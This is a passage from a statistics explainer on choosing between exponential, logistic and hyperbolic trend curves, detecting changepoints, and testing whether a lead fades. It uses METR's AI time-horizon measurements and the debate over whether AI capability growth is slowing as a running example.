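When growth isn't steady, the straight line also misses because it has the wrong shape, but over a short record that error may be the smaller of the two. In the example with the doubling growth rate, the straight line misses the tenth reading by about 0.27 in logs and the bent line by 0.32. The straight line is still closer ten quarters beyond the end of the record, but neither forecast is much use by then, because the typical miss is a factor of about four for the straight line and six for the bent one.

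An expanding-window test can select the exponential even when growth is accelerating, if the record is too short for an estimate of the acceleration to improve the forecast. Ten readings also give only about five forecasts, each made from nearly the same data as the last, so one unusually noisy reading can decide which curve the test selects.

METR faced the same trade-off elsewhere in its analysis. To estimate a time horizon from passes and failures, it fits a curve to each AI model's results, showing how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR repeatedly held out a family of related tasks and predicted the results from the rest. A version with one slope shared by all models predicted better than the standard version, which fits a separate slope for each model.

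### Minutes or logarithms of minutes

The scale on which the analyst measures each curve's errors can matter more than the criterion used to compare the curves. The table below has eight invented readings in minutes. The exponential curve doubles from each reading to the next, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 160 minutes.

| Reading | Measured | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
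| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| 7 | 90 | 64 | 90 |
| 8 | 130 | 128 | 132 |

When error is measured in minutes, the logistic curve fits much better than the exponential, with a mean squared error of 4.9 against 93. Nearly all of the exponential's error comes from the seventh reading. In logs, the exponential fits better by an even larger factor, with an error of 0.02 against 1.4, because the logistic curve predicts a twelfth of the measured value for the first reading.

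Fitting in minutes is appropriate if an instrument is off by about two minutes whatever it measures, and fitting in logs if the errors are proportional to the reading, as when people differ in speed on a task. The AICs of the two fits aren't directly comparable, because their likelihoods refer to different quantities. Adding twice the sum of the logs of the readings to the log fit's AIC makes them comparable. With that correction, the exponential with proportional errors has the lower AICc here by more than ten points.

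Fitting a curve on a log scale gives old measurements as much weight as recent ones, so an earlier period of slower or faster growth can hide a recent change.

### The dispute over AI time horizons

This choice of scale is central to a disagreement about AI progress. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They fitted a straight line to the log of the horizon, which accounted for 98 percent of the variation. A straight line can also account for most of the variation in a curve, so that figure is only weak evidence that the growth rate is constant. They also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve, and the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either.

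Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They chose the curve with the smallest mean squared error in the horizon itself. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. The mean squared error was 27 for this curve and 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

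The logistic curve has one more parameter than the exponential, but that explains little of the gap. If the two errors were comparable, the better fit would lower AICc by 38 points with 15 models, and the extra parameter would raise it by 3.8. As Ge and colleagues themselves point out, the errors aren't comparable, because METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in logs, while the 340 is calculated from errors in minutes. An exponential fitted in minutes would have had a lower error. The comparison in minutes also depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10 percent adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a five-minute horizon by 50 percent adds about 6.

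The mismatch also distorts another result in the same paper. Ge and colleagues built a model that multiplies a curve for basic ability by a curve for reasoning, and fitted it to the passes and failures on individual tasks. The version with exponential parts scored 2,875, eight times worse than METR's plain exponential, even though METR's curve is a special case of it. A more flexible curve can't fit worse than its special case on the scale used for fitting, so the gap arose because the score used a different scale.

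All of these scores are also in-sample, meaning that each curve was scored on the same data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they had no alternative with 15 models. Only three of the 15 models came out after the fitted inflection date, which was five and a half months before the end of the record. In the simulated outbreak, logistic fits placed the inflection near the date of the forecast regardless of when it really occurred.

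A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so a fitted curve predicts a ceiling that later readings can test. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's scores for the models on either side of 6 June 2025: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the fitted curve's inflection point lies between these scores, its ceiling is about 3 to 3.7 hours.

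METR had measured a model above that ceiling before 9 February 2026, the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that model at about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66, so even the bottom of the range is above the ceiling. In May, METR published a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. METR next updated the chart on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra now handles tasks of about a working week, more than ten times the ceiling.

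Measurement errors are too small to make a ceiling plausible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human task times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The doubling time could also change if METR happened to assign stronger people to the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

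The old exponential also predicted badly, though less so. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 10.5 hours by 20 November 2026, about a quarter of a 40-hour week. Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an 80 percent chance that the figure would be below about 40. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

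Although the single logistic curve failed, the broader argument that Ge and colleagues made with their two-part model remains unsettled. They proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until it passes the last one, so a series of separate breakthroughs can look like one steady exponential. In their fitted model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stayed near METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The horizon has kept doubling since July, but the model allows for that if there has been another breakthrough. The model is therefore hard to refute with the time-horizon series alone, and testing it would require identifying the breakthroughs independently.

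*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, avoided the mismatch between scales by using the same model of passes and failures for every curve. It compared four paths for ability over time: steady growth, which makes the time horizon exponential; two accelerating forms, one of them quadratic; and an S-curve with a ceiling. The cross-validation scores differed by at most about 6 points, and by about 3 once older models were included, but the forecasts were far apart. The mean date for reaching a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take a person a month was September 2028 under steady growth and November 2027 under the quadratic form, while the S-curve almost never reached that level.

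Those scores measure how well each curve predicts held-out results within the record, so curves that forecast very different futures could score equally well. The analysis treats the human task times as exact, so its ranges are too narrow. The fourth form of growth, a power law, allows the time horizon to grow either more slowly or faster than an exponential. If that form is right, the analysis rules out slower growth.

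Comparing curves cannot correct for the uneven difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian found. Models moved quickly through the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, so the fitted curve would bend there even if the underlying ability grew at a constant pace.

### Dating an infinity

Like a logistic curve, a hyperbola is hard to distinguish from an exponential early on, but it rises above the exponential instead of falling below it. Readings taken long before t*, the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite, provide little information about when t* will occur. With ten equally spaced readings from a hyperbola whose r is 2, and noise of 0.10, the power to distinguish it from an exponential is about 10 percent if the time left until t* equals the length of the record. If the time left is a third of that length, the power is 74 percent, but it falls to 26 percent with noise of 0.20.

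The LessWrong analysis fitted a hyperbolic curve to METR's data on AI time horizons. Its Bayesian fit started with a range of plausible dates for a singularity, and the data hardly narrowed that range. The data therefore provide no evidence about when, or whether, a singularity will happen.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had a much better record for their world population forecast of 1960. Population growth had sped up enormously over almost two thousand years, so an exponential through the same data would fit badly, and any of the selection criteria would have chosen the hyperbola. It put the date of infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026. The table compares its later values with what happened:

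| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The margin of five and a half years on the date covered only errors in the fitted numbers and assumed the hyperbola would continue to hold. In 1990 the population was within about 5 percent of the formula's prediction, but it was growing a third more slowly than predicted. Total population is the sum of all past growth, so it responds late when growth changes. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, within a decade of the forecast being made.

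## Finding the date at which a trend changed

To catch a slowdown like the one in world population early, an analyst can test whether two trend lines with different slopes fit the readings better than one, and on what date the second would begin. That date is called a changepoint. The analyst runs the test once on a finished record, which has readings from both sides of the change, but repeats it on a live record whenever a new reading arrives.

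### Looking back: a known date

Segmented regression fits both lines at once. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series studies*, write the model as

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·D(t) + β₃·(t − T)·D(t) + error

where T is the date of the change and D(t) is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The first two coefficients give the level and slope of the old trend, β₂ is a sudden jump in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. On a log scale, β₃ is the change in the growth rate. An analyst who thinks the quantity can't jump leaves out β₂, so the two lines meet at T.

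If the analyst knows T beforehand, the usual test is the one the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares the sum of squared misses around a single line, S₀, with the sum around two separate lines, S₁:

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(n − 4)]

In the formula for F, 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and n − 4 is the number of readings minus the four coefficients of the two lines. With 20 readings and no real change, F exceeds 3.63 5 percent of the time. For F to exceed 3.63, the second line has to reduce the sum of squared misses by at least 31 percent.

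For example, suppose a series has 20 monthly readings with noise of 0.3 in logs, and its doubling time falls from seven months to four halfway through. The growth rate rises by 0.074 a month, but the standard error of the estimated rise is 0.047. Even if the analyst knows the date and the noise level, a test would detect the change only about 36 percent of the time.

### Looking back: an unknown date

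When the date of a change is unknown, the analyst can use the sup-F test, which calculates F at every possible date and keeps the largest value. Donald Andrews worked out its behaviour in 1993. The largest of many values is high even when nothing has changed. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the false alarm rate rises less than this, but it still rises enough that the ordinary cut-off is too low.

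An analyst who searches the data for the date of a change needs a higher cut-off for significance than one who tests a date fixed in advance. *Single Changepoint Procedures* (Lund and Shi, 2025) gives figures for the simplest case, a single jump in the average of a long series. For a fixed date, the averages before and after must differ by 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the analyst searches the middle 90 percent of the record for the date, the cut-off rises to 3.10 standard errors. With a fixed date, chance would produce a gap that large only 0.2 percent of the time.

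*RHTest (0.9)*, ETCCDI's guide to software that climatologists use to find jumps in weather records, includes a jump that is significant at the 5 percent level if its date was fixed in advance, but not if the date was found by searching. In a stretch of 38 January readings, the largest F statistic was 6.6, at 1933. Chance would produce a value that high about 1.5 percent of the time at a date fixed in advance. For a date found by searching, the 5 percent cut-off is 11.2. The jump therefore counts as significant only if the station's history documents a cause, such as a new instrument.

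Cut-offs based on theory for long series can be wrong for short ones, so Ratnasingam (2026) calculates them from the data in *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data*. The procedure shuffles the readings 999 times, finds the largest test value in each shuffled series, and sets the cut-off at the level that 5 percent of these values exceed. This works because the order of independent readings carries no information when nothing has changed. In a series with a trend, the analyst would have to shuffle the differences between the readings and the trend line instead. If errors carry over from one reading to the next, shuffling removes the pattern that causes false alarms, so the cut-off doesn't account for it.

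The search also has to skip both ends of the record, where one side of a candidate date would have too few readings to compare. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) lets the user choose how much to skip. Skipping 15 percent at each end of a 20-reading record means the search cannot find a change within the last three readings, which may matter most to somebody who has to act.

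Even a real change is hard to date. In the example with 20 monthly readings, the standard error of the date is about 3.6 months if the two lines meet, so the 95 percent range covers about 14 of the 20 months. A record of 40 readings, with the change again in the middle, would narrow the range only to about ten months. Anyone matching the date to a cause, such as the release of a particular AI model, has to allow for that much uncertainty.

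### More than one change

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes a procedure in which the analyst tests one break against none, then, if the test finds a break, two against one, and so on, commonly up to five. Five breaks in 20 readings would leave about three readings for each line. Two readings are enough to determine a line, so only one would be left to show how noisy the readings are.

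Bai and Perron found that their tests' false alarm rates and power were far from the intended values in smaller samples. The IMF working paper *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (2008) replaced their standard cut-offs with ones simulated for each dataset. These worked substantially better for most kinds of data with as few as 50 observations, which is still about twice the number of models in the METR record.

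The other approach is to choose all the dates together. It scores each way of dividing the record by adding the misfit within every segment to a fixed penalty for each changepoint, then chooses the division with the lowest score. A record of N readings can be divided in 2^(N−1) ways, which is 524,288 for 20 readings and, for a few hundred, too many for any computer to score one by one (Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2021, *Changepoint Detection*).

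Killick and colleagues found a shortcut, called PELT, in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). It builds up the best score one reading at a time:

Q(v) = lowest value, over all u before v, of Q(u) + C(u+1 … v) + penalty

Here Q(v) is the lowest score for the first v readings, u is the last reading before the most recent changepoint, and C is the misfit of a single line through the readings after u. If Q(u) + C(u+1 … v) is at least as high as Q(v), then u can never become the best place for the latest changepoint as more readings arrive, so PELT drops it. This saves much time on long records. With 20 readings, a computer can try every division, and the result depends on the penalty.

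BIC adds a penalty of 3·ln N for each new changepoint with its own level and slope. For 20 readings the penalty is 9.0, so a changepoint has to reduce the sum of squared errors by 36 percent to be accepted. The AIC penalty is 6, which requires a reduction of only 26 percent. Shi and colleagues left AIC out of their analysis because it often finds far too many changepoints.

### Jumps and persistent errors that look like a new slope

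A single jump late in the record can look like faster growth. For example, 20 noise-free monthly readings might double every seven months, except that the last five are 52 percent above that trend (0.42 in logs), perhaps because testers changed the benchmark. If an analyst fits two lines that meet, the best fit puts the changepoint at the thirteenth reading, with a doubling time of seven months before it and four months after, even though the underlying growth rate never changed.

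Later readings would distinguish a jump from a real change in growth rate. After a jump, they stay 0.42 above the old trend, whereas a year after the doubling time fell from seven months to four, they would be 0.89 above it. The analyst can also include the jump term β₂ from the start, but this raises the standard error of the slope change by almost half when only five of the 20 readings follow the break.

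Persistent errors can look like a change of slope too. With ten readings on each side of a known date, an autocorrelation (φ) of 0.5 in the noise raises a test's false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 19 percent, even if the analyst knows the noise level. Shi and colleagues note that jumps and persistent errors produce similar runs in climate data, and therefore advise allowing for both at once.

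In a short record, an analyst can't reliably tell whether errors persist. Turner and colleagues simulated series of 6 to 100 points, with 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of settings. Every method that estimated φ, the persistence of errors, put it too low in short series, and with fewer than 24 points the estimate was often negative. The Durbin–Watson test, the standard check for persistence, detected a φ of 0.8 in only 26 percent of 24-point series and never in series shorter than 12 points.

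The choice of statistical method can change how strong the evidence for a change in trend appears. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a hospital's monthly infection rates from 10 months before it began cleaning rooms with bleach and 24 months after. Six methods gave about the same estimated change in slope, but its p-value, the probability of a change at least that large if the cleaning had made no difference, ranged from 0.07 to 0.53.

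More data at each time point doesn't make up for having few time points if the right model is uncertain. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) estimated how Covid school closures changed the rate at which Dutch pupils learned maths, using test scores from more than 40,000 pupils. In one cohort, the basic segmented model gave a slope change of −7.3 points. Adding a separate term for the second lockdown changed this to −1.5, adding a curved trend instead changed it to +24.8, and adding both changed it to +38.5. The standard errors were all half a point or less, but they assume that the model is correct, and three time points after the first lockdown were too few to show which model was.

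### How often the look-back tests succeed

False alarms are relatively easy to control when errors are independent. Ratnasingam compared four methods, including PELT, on series of 20, 30 and 50 readings with no change, and their false alarm rates ranged from about 3 to 8 percent against a target of 5. The two methods tested in *Long signal change-point detection* (2015) also stayed near 5 percent, except on the shortest series, which had 10 readings.

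Detecting a real change is much harder. With 50 readings, Ratnasingam's own method found a jump of half a noise standard deviation 10 percent of the time, and PELT found it 8 percent of the time, not much better than the false alarm rate. The rates were 32 and 22 percent for a jump of one standard deviation, and 76 and 69 percent for a jump of one and a half. Detection was worse in series of 20 and 30 readings. All of these simulations used jumps in level, with no trend to estimate.

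El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, measured how much harder a break is to detect when its date is unknown. Using series of 100 observations, they made each break just large enough for a test at the known date to reach a given significance level. That test would detect a borderline break about half the time. The best tests that had to find the date detected such a break less than 40 percent of the time. A test based on the cumulative sum of forecast errors detected even the largest breaks 25 percent of the time, at a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

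*A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) simulates changes of slope at a known date in series of 10 to 100 periods. Results at 10 periods were consistently unreliable. With 20 periods, a break in the middle and autocorrelation (φ) of 0.5, the slope must change by half a noise standard deviation per period to be detected with 80 percent power. If the noise standard deviation is 0.3, the doubling time would have to fall from seven months to about 2.8. With 60 periods, a fall from seven months to 4.8 is enough.

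### Watching live: the running sum

Rerunning a look-back test each month on a live record raises too many false alarms. With 24 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71 percent. Monthly reruns use overlapping data, which makes the chance lower but still too high. In simulations that started monitoring after 30 readings, *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) found that uncorrected tests raised false alarms more often than intended, while the standard corrections for repeated testing were so strict that they missed real changes.

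The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule designed for live data in the 1950s, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. (The cumulative-sum test that El-Shagi and Giesen studied is a look-back test with a similar name.) For each new reading x(t), the analyst calculates how much more probable it is under the new regime than under the old, takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running total that can't fall below zero:

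W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ln[f₁(x(t)) / f₀(x(t))])

Here f₀ is the probability density of a reading before the change and f₁ the density after it. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Resetting W at zero keeps evidence against a change from building up over a long quiet period and delaying the alarm when a change does come.

Suppose readings average 0 before a change and 1 after it, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Each reading x then adds x − 0.5 to a running total, which is reset to 0 whenever it would fall below 0. If the readings are 0.3, −0.8, 0.9, 1.6, 0.7, 2.1, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.9, the total goes 0, 0, 0.4, 1.5, 1.7, 3.3, 4.2, 4.5 and 5.9. With a threshold of 4.6, the alarm sounds at the ninth reading.

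The threshold controls γ, the average time between false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states the standard guarantee that a threshold of ln γ keeps that average at γ readings or more. The example's threshold of 4.6 is ln 100. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule with the same γ has a shorter worst-case average delay if f₀ and f₁ are known.

### Watching live: Bayesian online detection

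Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep track of the run length, meaning the number of readings since the last changepoint. Instead of one running total, the analyst has a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when a reading arrives:

1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new reading is, given only the earlier readings in that run.
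2. Multiply the result by the run length's current probability and by 1 − H, where H is the hazard rate, the chance of a change at any one reading. This is the weight for the run continuing, now one reading longer.
3. Multiply the same products by H instead and add them up. This is the weight for a change having just happened, which sets the run length to zero.
4. Divide every weight by the total, so that they sum to 1, and update the estimates belonging to each run.

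For example, suppose H, the probability of a change at each reading, is 5 percent. The analyst gives a 90 percent probability that the current trend has lasted twelve readings and a 10 percent probability that it has lasted two. The next reading is five times as probable under the shorter run as under the longer one. After the update, the longer run has a probability of 61 percent, the shorter run 34 percent, and a change that has just happened 5 percent. A second reading that favors the shorter run by the same ratio raises its probability to about two thirds.

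With a constant hazard rate H, the probability of a change at the latest reading always equals H, however strange the reading was, because the new run has no data yet. Evidence for a change appears only as probability shifts towards short runs, which takes several readings.

Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on long records, including 4,050 measurements from drilling a well and more than a century of weekly data on coal-mining disasters. They modelled the readings in each run as independent draws from one distribution. To follow a trend, the analyst has to fit a line within each run instead, and each new line needs two readings before it has a slope. The analyst also has to choose H, the prior probability of a change in any month, and a record with at most one change gives little evidence of how often changes occur. Setting H at one in 24 instead of one in 120 makes a change in any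 month five times as likely before the data are considered.

### How long a speed-up goes unnoticed

The delay of the CUSUM rule follows a simple formula, which Gary Lorden proved in 1971 for large γ:

detection delay ≈ ln γ / I

I is the information per reading, the average amount that a reading after the change adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), an alarm needs ln γ units of evidence and each reading supplies I units on average, so no rule can have an expected delay shorter than ln γ / I. When the average shifts by δ, I is δ²/2σ². In the worked example that is 0.5, so the expected delay is about nine readings. The alarm there came after seven because the readings happened to be high. Since the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, raising γ from 100 to 1,000 makes false alarms ten times rarer but lengthens the expected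 delay by only 50 percent.

A change of slope needs a different calculation. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that for data that are not independent and identically distributed, the formula holds if the average evidence per reading settles down to a constant, and here it keeps rising. If growth speeds up by β a month, the gap above the old trend after i months is βi, and that month's reading adds (βi)²/2σ² on average. Over n months these add up to roughly β²n³/6σ². Setting the sum equal to ln γ gives

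n ≈ (6σ²·ln γ / β²)^(1/3)

If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the growth rate rises from 0.099 to 0.173 a month, so β is 0.074. With noise of 0.3 in monthly log readings and γ at 100 months, or about one false alarm every eight years, n is 7.7. The first four months supply only a fifth of the evidence needed for an alarm. By the eighth month after the change, the quantity has quadrupled and is 81 percent above its old trend.

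| Doubling time, before and after | Noise | γ (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 4 months | 0.3 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 7 to 4 months | 0.3 | 1,000 | 8.8 |
| 7 to 4 months | 0.15 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 7 to 5 months | 0.3 | 100 | 11.7 |
| 7 to 6 months | 0.3 | 100 | 20.9 |

These figures apply when the noise is measurement error. If it is process noise and φ is 1, each month's growth adds the same small amount of evidence, β²/2σ², and the original formula applies. The delay is then 150 months with monthly shocks of 0.3 and about 17 months with shocks of 0.1.

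### What lengthens the delay in practice

The eight-month delay is also correct only if the analyst knows the old trend exactly. In practice the analyst has to estimate it from the readings before the change, and any error in the slope makes the line less accurate the further it is extended. With two years of earlier monthly readings, it takes eleven months to get the same amount of evidence. With one year it takes 23 months, and this is still optimistic because it assumes the analyst already knows when the change happened. Linden's simulations are consistent with this. At a φ of 0.2, a slope change of this size takes about 30 periods to detect with 80 percent power, 15 of them after the change.

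Irregular releases lengthen the wait, especially when no models come out in the later months. If AI models come out in each of the first four months after the speed-up and then not again until the tenth, the expected evidence by then is 4.0 units, short of the 4.6 needed.

Keeping only record-setting models also distorts the series. If one model's score is too high by one standard deviation of the noise, typical later models won't set a record for three months at the old growth rate. The best score among four equally capable models is, on average, about one standard deviation above their true level. If companies went from releasing one model a month to releasing four, record scores would therefore rise by about 36 percent at a noise standard deviation of 0.3, even if no model were better. In a short series, that jump in level can look like a change in slope.

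## Testing whether a lead fades, persists or grows

Whether the gap between two rivals will close depends on the gap's persistence coefficient, φ, not on a change in one rival's growth rate alone. Analysts usually measure the gap as a log ratio. An estimate of φ below 1 suggests that the lead will fade, and an estimate above 1 suggests that it will compound. On a short record, though, the usual estimate is too low, often by enough to make a lasting lead look temporary.

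### The downward bias in φ

To estimate φ, the analyst regresses each reading on the one before it, with a constant to allow for an unknown normal level. The least-squares estimate misses the true φ by

Σ(x(t−1) − x̄)·e(t) / Σ(x(t−1) − x̄)²

where e(t) is the new shock in period t and x̄ is the average of the record.

Part of the bias comes from using x̄ in place of the true normal level. The numerator contains −x̄·Σe(t), and the product x̄·Σe(t) is positive on average because the shocks contribute to x̄. A shock of size e adds about e·(1 + φ + φ² + …)/n to x̄, so the product averages about σ²/(1 − φ), where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The denominator averages about nσ²/(1 − φ²), so this part of the bias is about −(1 + φ)/n.

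The estimate would be too low even if the analyst knew the normal level. A shock that pushes an already high reading higher raises the estimate, but it also makes the next readings large, which enlarges the bottom line and shrinks the error. A shock back towards normal lowers the estimate and leaves the bottom line small, so that error keeps its full size. This imbalance adds about −2φ/n, and the total is

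bias ≈ −(1 + 3φ)/n

Statisticians have known of this bias since 1954, and *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) calls it severe for the commonly used estimators in small samples. The table shows its effect when the true φ is 0.9 and the true half-life is 6.6 periods:

| Readings | Average estimate of φ | Half-life it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.1 periods |
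| 20 | 0.72 | 2.1 periods |
| 40 | 0.81 | 3.2 periods |
| 100 | 0.86 | 4.7 periods |

With five years of quarterly accounts, a lead that takes 20 months to halve appears to halve in about six months. A lead that never fades (φ = 1) looks much the same, because the average estimate of φ from 20 readings is then about 0.75, barely higher than when φ is 0.9. Measurement noise lowers the estimate further.

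The analyst can correct the average bias by solving the formula for φ, which gives (n·estimate + 1)/(n − 3). With 20 readings, the correction raises an estimate of 0.72 to 0.9, but it also magnifies the random error by 18 percent and turns any estimate above 0.8 into a φ above 1. Without correction, an estimate of 0.72 implies a half-life of two periods. With correction, an estimate of 0.82 implies that the lead is compounding. The standard error of the raw estimate is about 0.16, so chance alone could easily produce the gap between 0.72 and 0.82.

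### Testing for a lead that fades

In 1979 the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published a test whose default assumption is that φ equals 1, so that shocks never fade. Subtracting the previous reading from both sides of the autoregression gives

x(t) − x(t−1) = a + (φ − 1)·x(t−1) + noise

If leads fade, a high reading tends to be followed by a fall, and the coefficient φ − 1 is negative. The test statistic is the estimate of that coefficient divided by its standard error.

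Because of the bias, this ratio is usually negative even when φ is 1. On a long record its median is about −1.6, so an analyst who used the ordinary 5 percent cut-off of −1.65 would find fading in nearly half of series that never fade. Dickey and Fuller's cut-off is about −3.0 for 25 readings. In the example with 20 readings, an estimate of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.16 gives a ratio of −1.8, well short of that cut-off.

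The stricter cut-off controls false alarms but leaves the test with little power. These are the approximate chances that it detects fading when a lead really does fade:

| Readings | φ = 0.8 (half-life 3.1) | φ = 0.9 (half-life 6.6) | φ = 0.95 (half-life 13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 50 | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| 100 | 87% | 33% | 13% |

The figures repeat along the diagonals because power depends almost entirely on n·(1 − φ), which is roughly 0.7 times the number of half-lives in the record. Leybourne, Kim and Newbold, in *Examination of Some More Powerful Modifications of the Dickey-Fuller Test*, also use n·(1 − φ) to compare tests in long records. Reaching 87 percent power takes about 29 half-lives, or 50 years of quarterly accounts when φ is 0.9.

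More frequent readings over the same period don't help much. If an analyst replaces 20 quarterly readings that have a φ of 0.8 with 60 monthly ones, φ rises to 0.93, the cube root of 0.8, and n·(1 − φ) rises only from 4.0 to 4.3.

Failure to detect fading is only weak evidence that a lead is permanent. Suppose an analyst has 50 readings and thinks it equally likely that the lead is permanent (φ = 1) or fades by an average of 10 percent per reading (φ = 0.9). The test fails to detect fading 95 percent of the time if the lead is permanent and 88 percent of the time if it fades. That result raises the probability that the lead is permanent from 50 to 52 percent.

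*Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, by Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock, presents a better test, which gains substantial power by estimating the normal level in a way that allows for φ being close to 1. The gain shrinks when the record starts far from the normal level, as it would if someone began collecting data because a firm had surged ahead. Leybourne and his co-authors compared eleven modified tests on simulated series of 75 and 150 readings. One of the two they recommend runs the Dickey–Fuller regression on the series forwards and then backwards, and keeps whichever result gives weaker evidence of fading. A fading series has the same statistical pattern in both directions, so the second run adds information, and the cut-off can be less strict.

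In long records, three of the modified tests come very close to the highest power any test could have, so better test statistics can't add much. The original test isn't unusually weak either. Gonzalo and Lee (1995), in *No Lack of Relative Power of the Dickey-Fuller Tests for Unit Roots*, found that ordinary tests of whether φ equals some value below 1 have similar problems with power and false alarms, and in many situations worse ones.

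The test can also indicate fading when there is none, because measurement error looks like mean reversion. If a lead is permanent and the error's variance is twice that of the real shocks, the changes in the series have a moving-average coefficient of −0.5, so half of each surprise reverses in the next period. Leybourne and colleagues simulated permanent series with this coefficient, and all twelve tests raised far too many false alarms, particularly with 75 readings and a trend in the regression. The problem worsens as measurement error grows relative to the real shocks, which moves the coefficient toward −1. According to *A Characterization of the $M$-tests Under Nearly Integrated Nearly White Noise* (2026), one family of tests designed to control these false alarms often misses real fading when the coefficient is near −1. A better test could in principle detect fading as well in that case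 as it would with clean data.

Changes partway through the data cause errors in both directions. A one-time jump to a new normal level makes a series that fades quickly look persistent. A change in the size of the shocks can badly distort the false alarm rate of the original Dickey-Fuller test, although the version by Elliott and colleagues held up well when Steven Cook simulated such changes in *Finite-Sample Properties of the GLS-Based Dickey-Fuller Test* (2004).

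### Taking fading as the default

The KPSS test, which four econometricians published in 1992 and which carries their initials, starts from the opposite assumption, that deviations fade. The analyst subtracts the average from every reading and adds up the results to get running totals S(t). If deviations fade, highs and lows soon cancel and the totals stay small. If shocks last, the series spends long stretches on one side of its average and the totals grow. The statistic is

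Σ S(t)² / (n²·s²)

where s² is an estimate of the variance that allows for errors carrying over between periods. A value above 0.463 rejects fading at the 5 percent level.

In a short record, slow fading also produces long stretches on one side of the average. In *Testing for unit roots based on sample autocovariances* (2020), the KPSS test wrongly rejected fading in 10.4 percent of simulated 40-reading series when φ was 0.5 and in 51.2 percent when it was 0.9.

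Analysts often run both tests and trust the result when they agree. But with a φ of 0.9 and 40 readings, the Dickey–Fuller test detects fading only about 10 percent of the time. So in at least 40 percent of such series, both tests would indicate a permanent lead even though the lead halves every 6.6 periods.

### Testing for a lead that feeds on itself

Economists developed tests for φ above 1 to look for bubbles in asset prices. If investors pay more for a share than its dividends justify, they must expect the excess to grow at least as fast as the interest rate, or they would sell. The excess therefore has a φ above 1, and econometricians call such a series explosive.

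The tests use Dickey and Fuller's regression but look for unusually high ratios. Because of the downward bias, the cut-off for a single test on a long record is about −0.08. An estimate of φ slightly below 1 can therefore be evidence that the true value is above 1.

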